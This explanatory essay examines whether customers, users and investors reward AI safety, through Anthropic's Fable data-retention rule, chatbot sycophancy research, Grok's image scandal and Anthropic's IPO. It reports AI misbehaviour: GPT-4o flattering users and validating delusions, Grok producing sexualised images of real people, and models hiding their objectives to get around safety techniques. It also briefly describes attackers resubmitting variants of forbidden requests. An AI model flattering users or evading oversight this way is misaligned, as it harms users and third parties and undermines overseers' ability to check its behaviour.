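When a company warns that its model can break into computers, customers also learn that the model is very good with code. The warning can therefore work as an advertisement even if it is sincere and accurate. In *Anthropic's Safety Superpower*, Thompson (2026) sympathises with cynics who regard such warnings as marketing, but also found Fable very impressive and could believe that its hacking ability justified a cautious release.

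This makes it harder to tell what customers are paying for. Some may choose Anthropic because it takes the dangers of AI seriously, and others because a dangerous model sounds like a powerful one. The second group is paying for capability and would pay as much for a model with weak safeguards.

There is little evidence that a model becomes much more popular when officials call it dangerous. The March designation is a poor example because it followed a disagreement about contract terms. The June order is a better one, but Anthropic's share rose by only 1.4 points that month, according to Ramp's *Our latest data on China vs. the American AI Labs*, and by 1.1 points in July. Both gains were smaller than May's. However, any extra interest in Fable would have been slow to turn into sales, because at the end of June only about 100 named American companies and agencies could use Anthropic's latest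 models.

### Thirty days of logs

Fable 5 also came with a safeguard that had a drawback for some customers. Many businesses had arranged for "zero data retention", under which Anthropic did not keep the text they sent to Claude or Claude's answers. From 9 June, Anthropic required 30 days of retention for Fable and similarly capable models. Consumers saw no change, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

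Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that some misuse can be seen only by looking at many requests together. An attacker may send hundreds of slightly different versions of a forbidden request, hoping one will get through. A spying or extortion campaign may consist of many small tasks that look harmless one at a time. If the developer discards each request immediately after checking it, nobody can connect the requests to each other.

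By default, Anthropic's staff could not read the stored conversations. A small group of approved reviewers could do so in certain cases, such as when an automated system flagged possible harm, and a tamper-proof log recorded every access. Anthropic deleted most of the data after 30 days but could keep flagged material for up to two years, according to CX Today's *Fable 5's Double Exposure*.

The logs mainly protect strangers, such as a hospital that a criminal might attack with Claude's help. Customers benefit too if the monitoring catches someone who has stolen their login details. But they also bear the burden, because their confidential material stays for a month on a system they don't control.

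Within days, Microsoft restricted its employees' use of Fable while its lawyers reviewed the new terms, PYMNTS's *Anthropic's 30-Day Data Policy Exposes Enterprise AI Governance Gaps* (2026) reports. It was reportedly concerned that confidential information and customer data would pass through the model. Employees could still use other Claude models under zero data retention, according to Inbenta's *Microsoft Bars Employees from Claude Fable 5 Over Anthropic Data Retention Rules* (2026), so Microsoft probably objected to the logs and not to Anthropic as a supplier. Meanwhile, Microsoft offered Fable to its own customers, according to TelecomLive's *Microsoft is not the only company 'warning' about using Anthropic Claude Fable*.

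In September, it emerged that four more companies had limited where their staff could use Anthropic's most advanced models. PYMNTS's *Nvidia and Palantir Restrict Anthropic's Fable Over Data Retention* (2026) names them as the chipmaker Nvidia, the software company Palantir, the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton and the drugmaker Novo Nordisk. Nvidia and Booz Allen tied their restrictions directly to data retention, but the reason is less clear for Novo Nordisk and Palantir. Palantir is a military contractor, and *Anthropic-Palantir Partnership at Risk After Pentagon Decision*, by Holmes, Muppidi and colleagues, had already reported that the Pentagon's decision might force the company to cut ties with Anthropic.

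Several large buyers put their own confidentiality first when it conflicted with a safeguard for strangers, though they may still have cared about hacking. Many companies have legal duties to protect their clients' information, and a bank or law firm may break the rules just by letting an outsider read it.

### Who holds the data

On 1 September Anthropic announced a replacement, which it had developed with more than 100 customers. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes a system that still looks for misuse over time but lets customers keep the data:

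| | June policy | September replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Who stores the data | Anthropic or the cloud provider | The customer, in its own cloud account and under its own encryption keys |
| Who looks for misuse | Anthropic's automated systems | Anthropic's automated systems |
| Who reviews a warning | Approved reviewers at Anthropic | The customer's own staff |

Customers choose which of the new controls they want. Anthropic doesn't charge for them, but customers that store their own data have to pay their cloud provider for storage. According to The Stack, OpenAI had introduced a similar policy a month earlier, so Anthropic also had a competitor to keep up with.

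Anthropic announced the new system before it was ready and planned to roll it out to customers in phases from the autumn. In the meantime, "eligible customers" could use Fable 5 and the new Fable 5.1 with zero data retention. Other customers remained under the standard policy, which Anthropic has since extended to Fable 5.2.

In *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*, Willing (2026) describes the change as Anthropic backing away after pressure from customers. That is a fair description of the exemption. Anthropic had argued that checking requests one at a time was not enough, and that reliable detection required keeping data "for a meaningful period of time". By that argument, exempt customers had weaker monitoring than before. The companies that pressed for an exemption may be unlikely to misuse Claude themselves, but someone who stole one of their passwords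 would have benefited from the weaker monitoring.

The finished system could be better than the June policy. A safeguard that leads large companies to avoid a model catches nothing at those companies, and their staff may move to a model with less monitoring. A bank's security team also knows what its employees normally do and can read confidential documents that an outsider may not be allowed to see. That should help it tell a stolen account from an unusual project.

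The safeguard is weakest after a warning, when it depends on the customer to act. A customer whose password was stolen has good reason to investigate, but one whose own employees are the attackers, or that would be embarrassed by the truth, has a reason to do nothing. The chemical companies in Responsible Care also assessed their own progress, though here an outsider's software at least issues the warning. Anthropic's announcement does not explain what happens if a customer ignores a warning, or how the system would link the parts of an attack spread across several customers' clouds. Anthropic also has not published figures on how much misuse either system caught. Customers can compare how well the two systems protect their privacy, but without those figures nobody outside Anthropic can compare how well they protect other people from misuse.

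### The price of Fable

The dispute over logs may have had little to do with how many businesses used Fable. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis* reports disappointing use of the model over its first month and blames the price:

| | Claude Fable 5 | OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the tokens that businesses bought from the developer | 6% | 25% |
| Share of what they spent on the developer's models | 11.4% | 23% |
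| Approximate price per million tokens | $10 | $5 |

Developers measure and charge for use in tokens, which are short pieces of text. Judging by Fable's shares of tokens and spending, businesses paid about twice as much per token for it as for Anthropic's other models. Ramp concludes that Fable was the best model on the market but that its extra performance was not worth the cost to most businesses. The businesses in this sample were somewhat more technical than Ramp's usual customers, so other businesses probably used Fable even less.

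Price explains why most businesses didn't use Fable better than the retention rule does. Those without a zero-retention arrangement could have used it on the same data terms as any other Claude model, but most didn't. Businesses were also trying to save money on AI generally. Ramp's *Cracks in the AI Thesis Part 2* mentions companies that had made cheaper models the default for all their staff.

But Ramp did not compare customers with and without zero retention, which would have been the most direct test. A few very large buyers can also matter more to Anthropic's revenue than thousands of small ones, and the companies known to have restricted Fable were very large. Later sales are unlikely to settle the question, because Anthropic announced a price cut along with its new safeguards. It made reusing text that Claude had already processed 75% cheaper, according to Axios' *Anthropic releases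 new models, cost structures and safeguards* (2026). A customer who returned to Fable that autumn might have done so because of the safeguards or the lower price.

### Why a supplier may do too little

A developer's safety work can benefit many business customers at once, but the developer has to recover the cost from each of them separately. Tsoy analyses this problem in a mathematical model with one AI provider and several competing companies that build products on its model. They make their decisions in this order:

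1. The provider decides how much to spend on making the model safer.
2. Each company bargains with the provider over its access fee.
3. Each company decides how much safety training to add for its own product.
4. The companies decide how much to produce and compete for customers.

Tsoy's example is a group of travel agencies that use a chatbot. If the chatbot gives a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. An agency's cost per booking is

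c = a + b/n^β

where a is the cost with a perfectly trained model, n is the amount of safety training data, b sets the size of the extra cost from accidents, and β determines how quickly that cost falls as the data increase. Both the provider and the agency can add to n, though the agency's own data are more useful because they come from the same kind of work.

Suppose a is $10, b is $8, β is 0.5 and n is in thousands of training examples. With 4,000 examples, a booking costs 10 + 8/2 = $14. With 16,000 it costs $12, and with 64,000 it costs $11, so each improvement requires much more data than the one before.

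Now suppose that four agencies each handle 1,000 bookings, and that the provider could raise n from 4 to 16 for $5,000. The agencies would save $2,000 each, or $8,000 in total, so the industry as a whole would gain $3,000. But if the provider and the agencies have equal bargaining power, the provider gets only half of the savings through higher fees. It would receive $4,000 for work that cost $5,000, so it doesn't do the work. (This simplified version leaves out the agencies' own safety training and any change in the number of bookings.)

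The agencies would gain by jointly paying the provider another $1,000 or more, but they bargain separately, after the provider has already spent the money and can no longer threaten to withhold the work. With six agencies instead of four, the provider would receive $6,000 and go ahead. Tsoy therefore concludes only that the provider may invest too little. The provider also invests more when customers pay a flat subscription than when they pay by the token, as they do for Fable through Anthropic's API.

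The agencies, by contrast, may spend more on safety than is best for them as a group. An agency that reduces its accident costs can win business from the others, and it ignores what they lose. Fierce competition can still reduce total safety spending, because it leaves each agency with less profit to protect.

In Tsoy's model, a legal minimum standard never lowers safety investment, though a very strict one may make the provider leave the market or discourage companies from using AI. Tsoy assumes that the law is perfectly enforced and that companies know how much safety work the provider has done, so the provider cannot gain by faking safety. This removes the central difficulty of a credence good.

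Tsoy also leaves out catastrophic risks and considers only smaller errors that become steadily rarer with more training data. These errors hurt the company that uses the AI by damaging its reputation or leading to a fine, whereas the harm that Anthropic's logs were meant to prevent falls mostly on others. If a criminal uses Fable to attack a hospital, a travel agency's cost per booking stays the same, so the agency has no reason to pay more for monitoring that might have stopped the attack. A bank with strict confidentiality rules may even demand a discount for accepting the monitoring.

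## Chatbot users: flattery, harm and switching

Anthropic kept records of its business customers' requests mainly to protect strangers, and some customers objected. With chatbot flattery, which AI researchers call sycophancy, most of the harm falls on the users themselves. The chatbot agrees with users, praises them or takes their side when an honest answer would serve them better. Users might avoid such a product out of self-interest, but many people enjoy being agreed with, so a company may lose customers by making its chatbot more honest.

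### The April 2025 update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. Users soon complained of absurd praise. When one asked as a joke whether a "soggy cereal cafe" was a good business idea, ChatGPT replied that the idea had potential, according to the New York Times investigation *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025). OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the model had also validated users' doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

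OpenAI trains its models by having them write answers, scoring the answers with several "reward signals", and making high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on ChatGPT's thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons. A thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but users sometimes favour answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that this signal and several other changes had together weakened the main signal that limited sycophancy, although each change had looked beneficial on its own.

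Before release, the update generally did well in automated tests and in an A/B test, in which a company gives a new version to a small number of users and compares their ratings and habits with those of other users. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI's release process had no test for sycophancy, and the company chose to trust the users who had tried the model. It later called this decision "the wrong call".

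Hill and Valentino-DeVries, who interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees, report a more specific warning from the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone. The team thought the new version, known inside the company as HH, was too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had set up a chat channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. According to OpenAI, however, hands-on testers had not explicitly flagged sycophancy. In the A/B test, users preferred HH and were more likely to come back to it daily.

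OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late on Sunday 27 April and began withdrawing the update the next day. Public criticism got the fault corrected within days, although it had looked like a success in the A/B test, because the flattery was so extreme that users could notice it and share examples. Milder flattery is harder to notice. OpenAI went back to its late-March version, which Sam Altman, the chief executive, also considered too sycophantic, to keep that version's gains in maths, science and coding.

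### Daily users as a target

Hill and Valentino-DeVries found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. Case reports can't establish how often chatbots cause such crises, but OpenAI's own figures give a rough idea of how many people might be at risk. From a sample of conversations, it estimated that 0.07% of users, or about 560,000 people, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. An A/B test with 10,000 participants would include about seven such people, too few to change the average rating even if the new version did them serious harm.

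The number of daily returning users is also an ambiguous measure of quality. OpenAI's spokesperson said that returning users show ChatGPT is useful, and many of them surely do find it useful. But when OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology followed 981 people for a month, those who used ChatGPT most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have harmed them, or people who were already lonely may have used it more. In either case, some of a rise in use could come from people who are doing badly.

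In August 2025 OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against users' delusions. Psychiatrists at Stanford found that GPT-5 recognised mental health problems better, though it still missed harmful patterns over long conversations. Some users called it cold and felt they had lost a friend. They demanded GPT-4o back, and OpenAI restored it for paying subscribers within days.

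By October the head of ChatGPT, Nick Turley, had declared a "Code Orange" over competition, according to four employees. He wrote that the safer version was not connecting with users, and linked to a memo that set a goal of increasing daily users by 5% by the end of the year. Altman said the company had mitigated the serious mental health issues and could now let ChatGPT be friendlier. OpenAI also gave customers a choice of personalities. Its managers evidently believed that a safer chatbot could drive users away. But rivals such as Google were also improving their products, so OpenAI's difficulties that autumn are weak evidence of how many people wanted the flattery back.

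### Experiments on flattery

Experiments can separate the effect of flattery from other differences between models. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, ran three experiments with 2,405 participants. In the most realistic one, 800 people each discussed a real conflict from their past over eight turns with an AI that either endorsed or disapproved of what they had done.

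People who talked to the flattering version rated themselves about 25% more "in the right" and were about 10% less willing to repair the relationship. Across the experiments, participants rated flattering answers 9–15% higher in quality and trusted the AI 6–9% more. They also rated themselves about 13% more likely to return to it, though the researchers did not observe whether they returned. Some of the harm fell on people other than the user. When participants wrote to the other person in the conflict, 50% apologised or admitted fault after a flattering reply, compared with 75% after a disapproving one.

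The experiments had no neutral AI for comparison, so participants may have been avoiding criticism more than seeking praise. Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) included a neutral AI in *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*. They had 500 people talk briefly to a flattering, a neutral and a challenging AI, without labels and in random order, and then choose one to continue with. People chose the flattering AI 54.6% of the time, compared with a third under an even split. Those who chose it tended to say that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging AI more often said that it gave the most objective advice.

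The preference lasted through a three-week trial with 1,364 people, in which those assigned to the flattering AI consistently found it more helpful than others found the neutral one. They also became slightly less satisfied with their real social lives, scoring 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. Users would have trouble tracing such a small change to a chatbot, so flattery is partly a credence good. But in another of the team's experiments, with 1,099 people, a single flattering conversation did not make people blame the other person in a conflict more than a neutral conversation did. Part of the effect on judgement that Cheng and colleagues found may therefore have come from the disapproving AI, which gave people a reason to reconsider. Cheng and Lee worked on both studies, so the second is not an independent replication.

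Naveed and Fain (2026) provide a more independent test in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*. They gave one OpenAI model different instructions and measured how often it stayed accurate when a user pressed it to accept a wrong answer. An "objective" version stayed accurate 81.9% of the time, the model without special instructions 59.6%, and a strongly flattering version 8.7%. Nearly 400 people then discussed policy or got feedback on emails using these versions or a mildly flattering one. They rated the objective version less respectful and less satisfying than all the others, and less trustworthy than the ordinary model. The flattering versions did not score detectably higher than the ordinary model, but with about 50 people per version in each task, the researchers could have missed a modest difference.

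The best evidence that users don't reward extra flattery comes from *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (Conlon and Schwardmann, 2026). The researchers gave 1,500 participants ten decisions each from a set of 30, such as how to invest or whether to share money. The ordinary chatbot was already sycophantic and offered 63% more arguments for a participant's initial leaning than against it. When the researchers made it more sycophantic, users rated it 0.07 points less useful on a five-point scale. They were also 1.5 percentage points less likely to want the same chatbot again, but that difference could easily be chance. They wanted the newer GPT-5.2 again 5.6 percentage points more often than GPT-4o, so they cared more about which model they got than about extra flattery.

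The results conflict less than they seem to, because the researchers compared flattery with different things:

| Experiment | Flattering AI compared with | What users preferred |
|---|---|---|
| Cheng and colleagues | An AI that disapproved of them | The flattering AI |
| Ibrahim and colleagues | A neutral and a challenging AI | The flattering AI |
| Naveed and Fain | An AI told to put accuracy first | The flattering AI |
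| Naveed and Fain | An ordinary chatbot | No detectable difference |
| Conlon and Schwardmann | An ordinary chatbot | The ordinary chatbot, slightly |

Users seem to penalise a chatbot that is blunter than usual, but extra flattery gains little or nothing. Conlon and Schwardmann suggest that companies have already found the level users like. All 54 other models they tested gave more supporting than opposing arguments, with no clear rise in sycophancy since 2024. Their results also suggest that the ordinary level of sycophancy does limited damage in many decisions. Despite its bias, the ordinary chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings on average and made their answers more accurate where a correct answer existed. They warn that the results could differ for more personal subjects, which Cheng's and Ibrahim's participants discussed.

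People dislike flattery when they recognise it. In Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues' *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), 877 people read conversations between a user and a chatbot, and they tended to view the chatbot favourably if it was enthusiastic and unfavourably if it was fawning. Users who notice flattery from ChatGPT are divided about it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found serious concern in about 9.5% of the online discussions it covered and positive feelings in about 10%, with some users comparing the validation to psychotherapy.

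Thumbs-up ratings from everyday use are a poor guard against the harm. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examines conversations in which Claude risked distorting a user's beliefs, values or actions. Users gave these conversations more thumbs-up than average. Ratings were below average when users had acted on the advice and regretted it, for example after sending a message Claude had drafted that damaged a relationship. But most users who had come to believe something false and acted on it still believed it, so a developer could not tell from their approval that anything was wrong.

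### From ChatGPT to Claude

Consumers sometimes leave a product because they disapprove of its maker. At the end of February 2026, after Anthropic refused the Pentagon's terms, OpenAI announced an agreement to supply the military. On 28 February Americans deleted the ChatGPT app at almost four times the previous day's rate, and one-star reviews rose by 775%, according to estimates by the app analysts Sensor Tower in *ChatGPT Uninstalls Surge Amidst Deal With US Department of War* (Lee, 2026). Claude became the most popular free iPhone app in the United States that day, and on 2 March it had more American downloads than ChatGPT for the first time.

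These percentages make the movement look bigger than it was. ChatGPT's daily users in the United States fell only 2% from the previous week. Visits to its website fell 17%, but Sensor Tower apparently compared a Sunday with a Monday, so some of that drop may be the usual weekend lull. ChatGPT's mobile audience was about 60 times the size of Claude's, so if 1% of ChatGPT's mobile users had moved to Claude, Claude's audience would have grown by about 60%. ContentGrip's *ChatGPT uninstalls spike after OpenAI's defense partnership sparks backlash* puts ChatGPT's worldwide mobile audience at 250.5 million people a day after the backlash.

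The dispute also does not explain all of Claude's rise. The app rose from 124th in Apple's American ranking on 28 January to probably somewhere in the twenties by 22 February, before the dispute peaked.

Sensor Tower's figures end on 3 March, too soon to tell whether the new users stayed. Downloads and app rankings count somebody who tries Claude for a weekend the same as somebody who uses it for years. Claude's in-app subscription revenue rose by 28% and then 25% on successive days, which suggests a little more commitment, but subscribers can cancel after a month.

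Many of the people who switched were probably making a political choice, objecting to a military contract at a time when the Trump administration was punishing a company for refusing one. ChatGPT had not suddenly become more dangerous to them. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quotes an analyst at the libertarian Cato Institute who applauded Anthropic for standing up to the government over its ethics and business choices. Someone could agree with the analyst without having a view on how carefully Anthropic tests its models. But mass surveillance and autonomous weapons are also safety issues, and they mostly endanger people other than the users who switched. Sensor Tower recorded what users did but not why, so its data cannot separate political motives from concern about safety.

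The episode does show that some consumers will act when the choice is simple. They had heard of both companies, news coverage presented one as having refused what the other accepted, and changing apps took a few minutes. Judging the companies' safety claims was harder. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, dismissed OpenAI's assurances about its contract as "safety theater", and ordinary users had little way to tell who was right.

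### Grok's growth during a scandal

Around the start of 2026, users of the social network X asked Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, to alter photographs of real women, and sometimes children, to show them in underwear or sexual poses. Grok produced many of these images and posted them publicly. Governments opened investigations, and Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked the chatbot. Because the product itself had done visible harm, the case is a more direct test of consumers' concern for safety than a contract dispute.

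Use of Grok grew. The table combines figures from the analytics company Similarweb, published by AIgazine, with Apptopia's estimate of market share, published by Fortune (2026):

| Measure | Earlier | During or just after the scandal |
|---|---|---|
| Monthly users | About 47 million (December 2025) | Just over 60 million (January 2026) |
| Monthly downloads | About 11 million (December 2025) | About 16 million (January 2026) |
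| Share of the chatbot app market | 1.6% (early 2025) | 15.2% (early 2026) |

In January, Grok also became one of the ten most downloaded apps on Apple's App Store for the first time, according to Appfigures' *Another Billion Dollar Month*.

Grok may still have lost some users over the scandal. January was its fourth consecutive month of growth, but it might have grown faster without the bad publicity, and the totals don't show how many people left in disgust and were replaced. Some newcomers may even have come for the images or out of curiosity about the news. If there was a boycott, though, it was too small to stop the growth.

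Many of the victims probably had no Grok subscription to cancel, and the people who requested the images got what they wanted. xAI faced no visible market penalty for this harm to third parties.

### Advertising safety

Anthropic has also presented safety to the general public as a reason to trust the company. Its 2026 television advertisement "There's hope in hard questions" opened with a burning house. It then cut to facial recognition software scanning a crowd, a person sleeping on a city street and rows of tombstones, while a voice asked questions such as "Can AI be trusted?" Altman wrote that he had thought the advertisement was satire.

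Altman runs a competitor, so his ridicule is weak evidence of how viewers reacted. However, Gioino (2026), in *What Anthropic's Dario Amodei can learn from the airline industry's painful lesson*, argues that the general public is likely to remember the frightening pictures and associate them with every AI company, including Anthropic. Gioino thinks warnings about catastrophe do appeal to engineers, business buyers and investors, who take them as a sign of diligence.

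The argument relies on a comparison with airlines. According to the historian Richard Popp, airlines in the 1930s already had unwritten rules against showing mountains, night flying, large bodies of water or maintenance work in advertisements, since any of these might remind people of crashes. Pan Am broke the taboo in the 1980s by promoting its security during a wave of hijackings and bomb threats. In December 1988 a bomb destroyed Pan Am Flight 103 over Lockerbie, Scotland, killing 270 people. The aviation security expert Glen Winn says the disaster convinced the whole industry to stop using the word "safe".

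Airlines' habits show what their marketing departments believed, which is weaker evidence than a measured loss of sales. Gioino also cites polls in which Americans distrust AI, but those polls did not ask about Anthropic's advertisement, and Amodei thinks people distrust AI because the industry hasn't delivered the benefits it promised. Pan Am's experience may also suggest that a company that boasts of its safety loses more after a disaster, which gives a careless company a reason not to boast. In the honesty condition, that larger loss makes a safety claim more believable.

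Carmakers are a counterexample, because they openly pursued five-star crash ratings even though crash tests vividly remind people of death. But they had independent ratings to advertise. Anthropic's advertisement gave viewers a reason to worry about AI without independent evidence that Claude was safer than its rivals.

Airlines could keep quiet about safety partly because regulators required them to operate safely. If AI developers adopted the same taboo where the law required little of them, consumers who wanted a safer chatbot would have even less information to help them choose one.

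## Investors in AI companies: the Anthropic share sale and other price evidence

Gioino thinks warnings about catastrophe appeal to investors, who could buy shares in Anthropic when it went public in November 2026. Before ringing the opening bell at the Nasdaq stock exchange, Dario Amodei said that AI would go very differently if people were "obsessed with safety" than if they paid it little attention, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic IPO raises record $81 billion at $1.5 trillion valuation* (2026). Share prices respond to news within minutes, and buyers lose money if they misjudge a company, so prices could in principle measure how much investors value safety more precisely than surveys or app downloads can. But it is hard to tell which piece of news moved a price.

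### How an event study works

An event study estimates how far a piece of news moved a share price. Researchers first compare the share's past returns with the market's to find its beta, the percentage by which the share usually moves when the market moves 1%. They then calculate

abnormal return = actual return − (beta × market return)

and, if the event lasted several days, add up the daily results.

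Suppose an AI developer worth $100 billion announces that it will delay a new model for more safety testing. That day the market falls 2% and the developer's shares fall 5%. The shares have a beta of 1.5, so the market's fall accounts for a 3% drop. The abnormal return is the remaining −2%, and investors seem to think the delay will cost the company $2 billion. But shares also move for no obvious reason. The −2% probably means something if the developer's abnormal return rarely exceeds 1% in either direction, but it can't be distinguished from chance if that return often reaches 4%.

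The method needs a clear date on which investors learned the news, a share that was already trading, and no other important news at the same time. In *The Social Risks of Generative AI*, Ceccarelli and Wang (2026) estimated betas from about 250 trading days and dropped companies with fewer than 70. Few frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable AI models, have a suitable share. OpenAI is still private, and Google earns most of its money from advertising.

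### What Anthropic told investors

Before selling shares to the public, an American company must publish a prospectus describing its business and the risks it faces. Anthropic published its prospectus on 26 October. *Anthropic's S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that risks took up about 94 of its roughly 300 pages. Anthropic warned that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", and that increasingly autonomous systems could take harmful actions on a large scale without human intervention. It also disclosed that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, which might make it harder for the company to measure how well they behave.

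Anthropic presented its views on safety as a business risk too. *Anthropic IPO filing warns of 'political backlash' over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) lists possible consequences, including investigations, worse treatment in government contracts and visa decisions, and enforcement that similar rivals might not face. Anthropic expected to keep speaking out anyway. It also warned that the dispute with the Pentagon could harm its reputation and lead customers to delay purchases, whoever won in court.

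These warnings are alarming for a prospectus but mild by Anthropic's standards. Nolan notes that Amodei has put the probability that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator Mowshowitz (2026) thought the company played down both the danger and its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety, to sound like a normal business. By his reading, Anthropic would accept embedded evaluators even if other companies didn't, but would slow the development of new models only if the whole industry did. Its business plan relied on using AI to speed up AI research, and it told investors that it would lose to its rivals otherwise.

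The prospectus also discussed the data-retention rule for Fable, so investors could see a safeguard that may have cost the company sales. Mowshowitz mentions the rule as one reason Anthropic's growth slowed in the third quarter, when revenue rose 45% to $16.8 billion. His other reasons include unpopular models and strong competition from OpenAI, so it is unclear how much the rule reduced sales.

Another way to judge Anthropic's commitment was to ask who could force it to put safety before profit. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, which must balance shareholders' interests against a public mission, and its Long-Term Benefit Trust is supposed to help keep it to that mission. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) predicted in June that some investors might pay less for the shares because of the company's legal duty to its mission. The financial data company PitchBook (2026)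 treated the Trust's future status and the founders' control as questions the prospectus would have to settle.

Mowshowitz concluded from the prospectus that the founders would largely run Anthropic through a special class of shares, and that they and the employees together could overrule the Trust. The Trust would take charge only after enough founders had left. This should reassure investors who feared that trustees would sacrifice profits, so a higher share price could reflect a weaker safeguard for anyone relying on the trustees to restrain the company.

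In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) objects that Anthropic counted the harm AI could do to its shareholders but left out harm to everyone else, such as the people in the Netherlands whom a fraud-detection algorithm wrongly flagged. A prospectus exists to protect investors, so it normally leaves out harm to others. But Chakravorti adds that Anthropic's separate disclosures about its public benefit describe its efforts and not the results.

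Investors could not move the share price in response to these warnings because the shares did not trade for another three and a half weeks. Most of the warnings were also familiar. Anthropic had been talking about catastrophic risk for years, and companies have a legal reason to list every danger they can think of, since omitting one may get them sued.

### The first days of trading

Anthropic set its offer price at $83 on 18 November, above the planned range of $70 to $78, as Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) reports. The table adds prices from EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Close 17% Above IPO Price After Early Retreat* (2026) and AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026):

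| Date | Price | Compared with the offer price |
|---|---|---|
| 19 November, first trade | $111.50 | +34% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| Following week, lowest price | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |

These prices could support the claim that investors rewarded Anthropic's approach to safety or that they punished it, depending on the dates chosen. Its safety performance can't have changed nearly as much as the prices did in eleven days.

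The 17% gain on the first day may not reflect investors' confidence, even though the Nasdaq Composite, an index of shares listed on Nasdaq, fell 2.3%. The gain is measured from the $83 price the company and its banks set, and sellers often choose a price low enough to be sure of selling everything. Anyone who bought at the first trade had lost 13% by the close.

The day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit, published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". An event study can't measure the statement's effect because there was no earlier market price to compare with later ones. The offer price came out above its range on the same day, but this doesn't show that investors ignored the criticism. The banks had been collecting orders before the statement, and no one knows what price they would have set without it.

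Anthropic's later fall coincided with a fall in AI shares generally. Reuters' *Anthropic's post-debut stumble delivers reality check for AI trade* (2026) attributes investors' gloom to doubts about whether AI spending would pay off soon enough, political obstacles to building data centres, and leadership turmoil at the chipmaker Nvidia. On Friday 20 November, when Anthropic was trading about 10% below its first close, many other technology shares were also down:

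| Company | Approximate fall on 20 November |
|---|---|
| Anthropic | 10% |
| AMD and Marvell (chipmakers) | more than 8% each |
| SpaceX | more than 6% |
| Nvidia | 6% |
| Meta | almost 3% |
| Amazon and Microsoft | less than 1% each |

Chipmakers, which don't decide how carefully AI companies test their chatbots, fell almost as much as Anthropic. Anthropic's slightly larger fall could be due to its high price, about 40 times the past year's sales, or to early buyers selling for a quick profit. Anthropic's shares closed below $83 the following Tuesday.

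Many of the buyers also had little reason to consider safety. Index funds, which automatically buy shares in every company in an index, could buy up to 30% of Anthropic's shares by the end of the year, according to an estimate Reuters cites. Seven technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia, bought $26 billion of shares at the offer price in a separate private sale, according to Anthropic (2026). Some of these companies do business with Anthropic, so they may have wanted closer ties as well as a return.

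Reports of Anthropic's value can also mislead, because they mix two measures. Market capitalisation is the share price times the number of shares that exist. Fully diluted value also includes shares the company may have to issue later, for example to employees with stock options. On 20 November, Reuters put Anthropic's market capitalisation at $1.2 trillion and its fully diluted value at $1.6 trillion, both at a share price of $87.28. Private investors had valued the company at $965 billion in May, so its value had risen by about 24% on the first measure and 66% on the second. The 66% figure is probably the fairer comparison, since private valuations usually include potential shares. Part of the increase was cash that new shareholders had paid in.

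### A delay and a 16% rise

On 30 November Amodei announced a delay that more closely resembles the event in the worked example. In an essay quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), he wrote that Anthropic had postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted to improve the model's alignment (how well its behaviour matches its developers' intentions) and protect it better against theft. Amodei called the delay "very substantial" because American frontier developers are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) reports that the company was also moving more than 100 technical employees from work on more capable models to projects such as alignment.

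This was a costly action with a known date, and it would have surprised investors who had concluded from the prospectus that Anthropic would not slow down alone. If investors thought the delay would badly hurt the company, its shares should have fallen. Instead, the shares rose 15.86%, while the Nasdaq Composite rose 1.45%, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 15.86% as U.S. Stocks Finish Higher* (2026).

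Anthropic had been trading for only seven days, so nobody could estimate its beta reliably. But the abnormal return is 14.4% with a beta of 1 and still 11.5% with a beta of 3, so the general market cannot explain most of the rise.

Other news might explain the rise in Anthropic's shares. AiSeek cites a New York Post report that investors expected Anthropic to announce a way of breaking a powerful form of encryption, which would have been impressive evidence of its technology. AI-related shares were also recovering faster than the wider market. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Shares Rise 11.4% Alongside CEO’s Federal AI Proposal* (2026) reports that the chipmakers Micron and Broadcom were up 7.3% and 4.9% at midday. Anthropic's own shares had gained about 11% on the previous trading day, before the essay appeared.

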